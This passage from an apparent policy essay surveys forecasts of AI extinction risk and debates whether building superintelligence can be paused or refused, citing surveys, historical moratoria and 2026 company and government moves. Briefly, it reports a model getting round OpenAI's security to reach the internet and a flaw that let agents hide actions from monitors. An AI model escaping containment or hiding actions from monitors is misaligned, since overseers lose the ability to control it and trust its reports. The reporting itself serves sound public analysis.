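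Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite four months of argument and prizes for persuading people. The disagreement may still be open to argument, since the exercise had practical problems. One participant complained on a forum that feedback took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten the question, and that his team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

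### How the short-run forecasts have fared

The tournament is now four years old, and some of its forecasts can be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines 38 questions with known answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this an 8.6 per cent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across that question and those on three tests of AI ability, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

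Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in neither group beat a formula that extended the current trend. People who forecast well also did not tend toward any particular view of the long-run risks, so these results do not show that the experts are right about extinction.

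The superforecasters' error about AI bears on one of their reasons for optimism, that very advanced AI might not arrive in time to do harm. To test how much this reason mattered, FRI later asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 to 6 per cent. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before this assumption and six times afterwards. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what such an AI would do, and would not be resolved by faster progress than the superforecasters expected.

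### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed many more people in much less depth. Its *FAQ* lists surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Some of these researchers were asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

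The 5 per cent is an estimate of the chance that AI will cause either human extinction or permanent human disempowerment, with no date set. People often quote it as the chance that AI will kill everyone, but someone who thought extinction very unlikely and permanent disempowerment quite likely could still answer 20 per cent.

The researchers' answers also varied with the wording. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of them saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. In the 2022 survey, the median was 5 per cent for extinction or severe disempowerment from AI in general, but 10 per cent when the question specified people's inability to control the AI as the cause. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because the general question already covers that cause. However,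 different people answered the two questions, and many gave round numbers close to the median, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

FRI found a far larger effect among the general public. When it asked people for odds ("1 in X") instead of a percentage, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. People may regard 1 per cent as the smallest sensible percentage to give, whereas thinking in odds may lead them to compare extinction with winning a lottery. An FRI employee suggested that experts and superforecasters would be much less affected, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters regularly work with probabilities. That is plausible, but a critic replied that even a much smaller effect could change the results greatly, and that it should be tested on experts.

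The choice of respondents matters too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question to people who had come to hear about the subject at Harvard. Their median before the event was about 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' median, but people who attend such a talk are presumably more worried than most. The same problem affects the tournament less visibly. Of its experts, 42 per cent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats extinction as a priority, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. These experts may have attended because they had good reasons to worry about extinction, or they may have picked up the worry from friends.

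### The newest estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026 about the risk of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The panel considered a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The median expert put the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid.

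Individuals inside the AI industry have recently given more alarming figures. In September 2026, Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reported that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports a similar 10 per cent estimate from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, alongside a 10 per cent estimate from more than 270 experts whom the MIT AI Risk Initiative consulted. The experts, however, estimated the chance of an event in the next five years that kills over a million people or costs over $100 billion, if nobody adds more safeguards. The two figures are not comparable, because a disaster that killed a million people would leave more than 99.9 per cent of humanity alive.

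Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable and these estimates are not. She is right that experience can hardly test them. Hubinger gave survival nearly 90 per cent, so his forecast would be consistent with humanity still being here in ten years, and if humanity is gone, nobody will be able to check it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) raises a similar problem about forecasting tournaments, which work best when people soon find out whether they were right. But governments must still decide whether to let companies build superintelligence, and a government that allows it is acting as if the risk were acceptable, even if it has not estimated that risk.

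### AI's share of the danger

The next table compares AI with all dangers combined. "Mass death" means that more than 10 per cent of humanity dies within five years.

| Who | Outcome | All causes | AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 16.7% | 10% | 60% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 6% | 3% | 50% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 1% | 0.38% | 38% |
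| Tournament experts, 2022 | Mass death by 2100 | 20% | 12% | 60% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Mass death by 2100 | 9% | 2.1% | 24% |
| Panel experts, 2026, rapid progress | Mass death by 2100 | 15% | 10% | 67% |
| Panel experts, 2026, slow progress | Mass death by 2100 | not published | 2% | about 30% |

The shares for the tournament's experts are rough because the AI figures come only from the AI specialists, while the totals come from experts in every field. The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4 per cent chance of causing mass death, almost twice the chance they gave AI, but thought it only a fifth as likely as AI to cause extinction. This fits the physical evidence that some people would probably survive a nuclear war.

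The superforecasters' estimate of the total risk of extinction is also more than twice the sum of their estimates for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters. Those add up to 0.47 per cent, and AI accounts for about four-fifths of that. FRI asked for the total separately, and the medians for each cause need not add up to the median for the total. But the superforecasters may also have allowed for dangers beyond those they were asked about, as Ord did.

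Subtracting AI's share from these risk estimates does not show how dangerous the world would be without AI, though it may seem to. Ord's other entries combine to about 9 per cent a century, or 0.09 per cent a year, close to the background hazard of 0.1 per cent in many of the earlier examples. In the tournament, the remaining risk is about 0.04 per cent a year for the experts and 0.008 per cent for the superforecasters. If those rates never changed, the chance of survival would fall to one half after about 760 years on Ord's figures, 1,700 on the experts' and 8,700 on the superforecasters'. The necessity claim would be true on all three sets of figures, but there would be little reason to hurry.

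### The question hardly anyone asks

Comparing building superintelligence with never building it requires the chance of extinction from *all* causes in each case. The risk attributed to AI leaves out any deaths that AI prevents, and may leave out deaths that AI makes more likely in a war or pandemic that people start.

Suppose a forecaster imagines 1,000 possible futures for this century, and people build superintelligence in 500 of them. The table gives two sets of beliefs about how many of the 1,000 futures end in extinction.

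| | If superintelligence protects people from other dangers | If AI makes other dangers worse |
|---|---|---|
| Built, and AI kills everyone | 40 | 40 |
| Built, and something else kills everyone | 5 | 45 |
| Never built, and something else kills everyone | 50 | 10 |
| All extinctions in 1,000 futures | 95 | 95 |
| Chance of extinction if built | 9% | 17% |
| Chance of extinction if never built | 10% | 2% |

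In a survey, both forecasters would put the chance of extinction at 9.5 per cent, with 4 points from AI and 5.5 from everything else. Subtracting AI's share gives 5.5 per cent for both, but the first believes the risk without superintelligence is 10 per cent and the second believes it is 2 per cent. The first should slightly prefer to build superintelligence, even though AI is the largest single danger in the survey, and the second should firmly oppose building it.

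None of the surveys above, and seemingly no published survey, contains the question that would tell these two people apart. In Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group's list of possible precursors of existential risk, one forecaster began an estimate with "If no ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence, but the estimate was a rough guess of a 25 per cent chance of mass deaths over ten years, far short of extinction. Questions about policy don't distinguish the two people either. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI development, but a researcher could want that while believing that humanity will eventually need superintelligence.

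The tournament came closer when FRI asked participants to estimate the chance of human extinction, assuming general AI by 2070. The wording covered extinction from any cause, but participants probably took it to mean extinction caused by AI, as Hadshar does in reporting it. If they took it literally, their medians of 1 and 6 per cent would mean that the arrival of such AI makes no difference to humanity's chances, because they equal the two groups' original totals. Only some of the people behind those totals answered this question, and FRI did not ask the matching one, in which general AI never arrives.

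The 2026 panel is the best available substitute because it compares two futures, one with rapid AI progress and one with slow. In the rapid future, the median expert's figures imply a risk of about 5 per cent for mass death from causes other than AI. In the slow one, the risk from AI is 2 per cent, roughly 30 per cent of the total, so the total is near 7 per cent and the risk from other causes is again about 5 per cent. Combining medians this way is crude, but it suggests that these experts either do not expect rapid AI progress to reduce the other dangers much, or expect AI to add about as much to them as it removes. On their figures, rapid progress roughly doubles the total risk of mass death this century.

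The panel's forecasts are some evidence against hurrying, but much weaker evidence on whether to build superintelligence at all. Even if progress is slow until 2030, somebody could still build superintelligence in the seventy years before 2100, and a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is not extinction. The forecasts also stop at 2100, while the case that humanity needs superintelligence depends mostly on dangers that add up over centuries.

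## Whether building it can be refused or delayed

Whether humanity would be safer without superintelligence matters only if people can choose not to build it, or at least to delay it. By 1998 Good thought that international competition left them no such choice. If he was right, there is no dilemma, because superintelligence will be built whether or not humanity needs it.

### The competition argument

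Good didn't spell out his reasoning, but it probably ran like this:

Premise 1: Whoever builds the machine first gains an enormous advantage over everyone else.

Premise 2: No country can be sure that its rivals have stopped.

Conclusion: Every country that can build the machine will try to, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did.

Getting advanced AI first benefits a country only if the country survives the launch. Suppose a government scores getting it first at 100, a world where nobody builds it at 80, a rival getting it first at 20 and extinction at 0. Suppose also that the risk of extinction at launch is the same whoever builds the AI, and that two countries in a race are equally likely to win. If the rival is building, the government always does better to build too. If the rival holds back, building is worthwhile only when the risk is below 20 per cent.

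Above that level, the decision depends on how much the government trusts its rival. At a launch risk of 30 per cent, the government should hold back if it is at least 74 per cent sure that its rival will. At 50 per cent, it needs to be only 40 per cent sure. Good's conclusion therefore follows unless governments both believe the danger is large and can check on each other.

### Four cases of restraint

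In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with *recombinant DNA*, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying new genes for toxins, drug resistance or cancer might escape. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied until February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules.

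Biologists gave up a few kinds of experiment for seven months. Nobody inspected their laboratories, but it helped them comply that few laboratories could do the work, the scientists knew one another, and public agencies paid for most of the research. Compliance got worse once money and fame were at stake. In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing to isolate the gene for insulin, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the authorities had not yet certified as safe. AI development now resembles the insulin race much more than the moratorium. A small group of specialists can still raise the alarm, but they work for companies that have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI.

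Nuclear testing shows how much it matters whether countries can detect violations of a ban. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958 without signing a treaty. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and soon exploded the largest bomb ever made. In 1962, nuclear powers carried out more tests than in any other year. The 1963 treaty, which lasted longer, banned tests in the air, under water and in space, where other countries could detect them. It allowed underground tests because the Soviet Union and the West could not agree on how many inspections to permit.

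Countries with nuclear weapons gave up only testing and could keep their weapons. Seismometers later made underground explosions much easier to detect. As of 2025, North Korea was the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon since India and Pakistan did in 1998, although the 1996 treaty banning all tests has never come into force.

Training the largest AI models also leaves signs that outsiders can look for, because it takes huge numbers of specialised chips and as much electricity as a city. Improvements in algorithms leave no such signs, and they reduce the number of chips a given system needs. A limit on computing power would therefore have to become stricter over time to remain equally effective.

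The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the worst precedent. It banned a class of weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western officials learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

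The United States gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for germs. It therefore lost little by keeping its word while the Soviet Union cheated, but a country that gave up superintelligence while a rival built it in secret could lose everything. Inspection poses a similar problem in both cases, because a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a data centre that runs a chatbot can also help to train its successor.

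Human cloning is the most complete case of refusal. Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and many countries soon banned the cloning of people. Chinese researchers cloned monkeys two decades later, but nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Few people wanted one, and early attempts would probably have meant many miscarriages and sick children. A single scientist could still break such a taboo, as He Jiankui did in 2018 when he announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls. Almost everyone condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. AI lacks the low demand that helped prevent human cloning, because each step towards superintelligence is profitable in itself.

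These cases show that competing countries can sometimes hold back. They also suggest that restraint lasts when people give up little or can check on one another, and neither condition now holds for superintelligence. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. But a government that accepted the fatality claim would have a reason not to cheat that the Soviet Union lacked, because it would expect to die from secretly building a superintelligence.

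### A treaty, a prohibition or a slower pace

Yudkowsky and Soares propose the strictest limits. They want an international treaty that would keep all powerful AI chips where inspectors can monitor them, and they suggest a threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. They would also ban publishing research on more efficient methods and have governments destroy an illegal data centre by force if all else failed. The treaty would have no time limit, but they hope that people, perhaps with enhanced intelligence, will one day be able to end it and build superintelligence safely. They accept the claim that superintelligence built with present methods would destroy humanity. Their plan makes sense only if humanity can survive a long wait, so they must reject the idea that it needs superintelligence soon.

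Much of the treaty depends on the ban on publishing research, because published research could help a secret project finish before inspectors find it. If a secret project needs three years and inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of finding it each year, it has a 12.5 per cent chance of finishing undetected. If better algorithms cut the work to one year, the chance rises to 50 per cent.

A much looser proposal attracted far more support. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton. People could sign without believing that superintelligence would probably be fatal, as long as they thought nobody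 should take the risk without better evidence and public consent. The statement leaves open whether humanity will eventually need superintelligence. It also doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition or how, which probably made it easier to sign.

Bostrom's principle of *differential technological development* is based on the assumption that a general halt is unlikely to work. He recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first. For AI, this could mean moving researchers and computing power from making systems more capable to making them safer. Bostrom takes seriously both the claim that humanity needs advanced AI to survive and the claim that AI would destroy it, and he applies the same idea when he argues for building superintelligence before nanotechnology. Governments would have to do less under this principle than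 under a treaty, but it is harder to tell whether anyone is following it, since much safety research also makes systems more useful.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts neither claim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he proposes three steps, not necessarily in strict order. AI companies would give independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with China and other authoritarian states. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. He thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn a great deal from present models, and he believes that an extra year or two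 would greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei nevertheless wants to keep building AI, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also expects AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. This is a limited kind of necessity claim, because humanity needs that defence only if somebody builds dangerous AI.

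His reason about authoritarian states is close to Good's, and it supports less than the other two because it is an objection only to one country stopping alone, not to a pause that binds everybody. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included all the relevant parties. If he would, he and the supporters of a treaty disagree mainly about what is possible. Otherwise, his case depends on the benefits and on his confidence in safety, which thezvi complains he asserts without explaining.

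On the same day, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They write that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but want to limit how far superintelligence surpasses people, raising the limits as safety methods improve. According to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*, they also write that the company would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. OpenAI therefore seems to reject the necessity claim, since someone who thought humanity would die out without superintelligence could hardly make that promise so easily.

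These limits would need a measure that everyone accepts. OpenAI suggests *perplexity*, which measures how well a language model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate it differently, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*. Nuclear negotiators had a similar problem. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and American officials suspected for years that Soviet tests exceeded this, partly because the rock at the main Soviet site carried shock waves better than the rock in Nevada. The two sides resolved this by measuring explosions at each other's test sites. AI companies would similarly have to let outsiders measure their best models.

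In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project says he thinks Amodei's plan is too weak (Lifland, 2026). He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, going as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

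That lead may be too short even for Amodei's plan. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that he writes that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. To gain a year or two of extra time, the United States would have to get China to slow down too, or extend its lead by restricting chip sales, which Amodei also supports.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

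In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic had thus accepted the competition argument, which it had once promised to resist.

In July, employees of several leading AI companies tried to make a joint slowdown possible by signing an open letter that asked for tools to verify it and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Fortune (2026) reports that they also wanted international coordination, and that some experts favour a deal like those on nuclear weapons. According to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI replied that AI might one day speed up its own development so much that the world would need to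 slow it.

The first pauses were short. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after one of them got round the company's security and reached the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Outside evaluators had separately found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its main safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

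Anthropic went further in November, although no incident had forced it to. It delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest and paused the general release of new frontier models. It also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presents the company's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

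These delays are real but probably make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. The next table gives median estimates from Lifland, who wants a much longer delay. The estimates are very uncertain.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each model | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

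Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay. The postponement does so little because research continues. Anthropic is still running smaller experiments, which UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) says will make up for part of the delay.

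Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. He and Lifland could both be right, because a company that releases a model late can lose customers without much delaying the industry's overall progress. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scornful of the 14 days. He compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car rather than slow down slightly. Even over the six further generations of models he imagines, the waits would total only 84 days.

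Governments have so far agreed to talk. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Amodei welcomed it but argues that compliance will be widespread only if the law requires it.

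The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents and expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives Bessent's account and a Chinese one, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control.

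None of this limits what either country may build. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding on military decisions does not appear in any written statement. Neither side has explained how it would check the other. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Still, modest contacts sometimes come before larger agreements. Washington and Moscow set up their emergency hotline in June 1963 and signed the treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later.

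Pressure for stronger rules is growing in Washington, and Lotz (2026) expects the balance of power there to shift soon, in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The American government has also shown that it can stop a company. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two of its most capable models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. That suspension kept customers from using existing models, which is easier than preventing a laboratory from training new ones.

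### How a pause could backfire

A pause could help less careful builders get ahead. Suppose a careful company would launch a superintelligence with a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone, and its reckless rival would launch one with a 30 per cent risk. If the careful company has an 80 per cent chance of being first, the overall risk is 14 per cent. If it pauses alone, halving its risk but cutting its chance of being first to 50 per cent, the overall risk rises to 17.5 per cent. If both companies pause and halve their risks, the overall risk falls to 7 per cent.

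In the same example, the careful company reduces the overall risk by pausing, even if no other company does, as long as it keeps at least a 64 per cent chance of being first. It can therefore be worthwhile for a company with a comfortable lead to give up some of it. Sources disagree about how large the leads are. According to Freedom Bunker, Google has released four new frontier models since mid-October, while its rivals were calling for caution. But thezvi thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei says, especially because catching up with the best models is easier than pushing beyond them. If Chinese companies depend on following American ones, an American slowdown would slow them too.

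Pausing together removes most of this problem, but competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking cartel laws. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Amodei wants governments to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* had earlier proposed a narrower arrangement, in which companies test their models for dangerous abilities and pause if a model fails, which would at least tie each pause to evidence. But companies would have to trust one another's test results, and NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

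A pause could also create a hardware overhang, meaning a stock of spare computing power. If a company's computing power kept quadrupling every year, as in Gan's scenario, the company would have sixteen times as much after a two-year pause. The burst of nuclear tests in 1962 shows that people can prepare for the end of a moratorium while it lasts.

This is a good objection to stopping only the training of large models. It is weaker against a treaty that also limits chips, or one that gradually raises the permitted amount of computing power. Companies would also buy fewer chips if they expected a long pause. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, rejects calls for a slowdown, and UA.News observes that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his company.

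A pause might also never end, which would be a disaster if humanity needs superintelligence. The conditions in the October 2025 statement would be easy to block, since scientists seldom reach consensus about a machine that nobody has built. Inspectors who could find every large collection of chips in the world might also gain a great deal of power, and they would have an interest in keeping it. Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of an AI company, makes a similar complaint about Amodei's plan. Freedom Bunker quotes him objecting that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

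How much this danger matters depends on how bad it would be never to build the machine. Suppose a pause would cut the launch risk from 20 to 10 per cent, and humanity would face no other dangers during it. If humanity is certain to die out without superintelligence, the pause is worthwhile only if it has less than an 11 per cent chance of becoming permanent. If humanity has a 77 per cent chance of surviving the next thousand years without the machine, the figure at the top of the range for the known dangers, then over that period the pause is worthwhile even with a 75 per cent chance of becoming permanent.

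The record also gives little reason to expect a permanent pause. The moratorium on recombinant DNA lasted seven months, the first halt to nuclear testing less than three years and OpenAI's pause 11 days. The ban on human cloning has lasted almost thirty years, but hardly anyone wants to break it. Companies, armies and patients would have strong reasons to want a pause on AI to end, so it seems more likely to end too early than to last forever.
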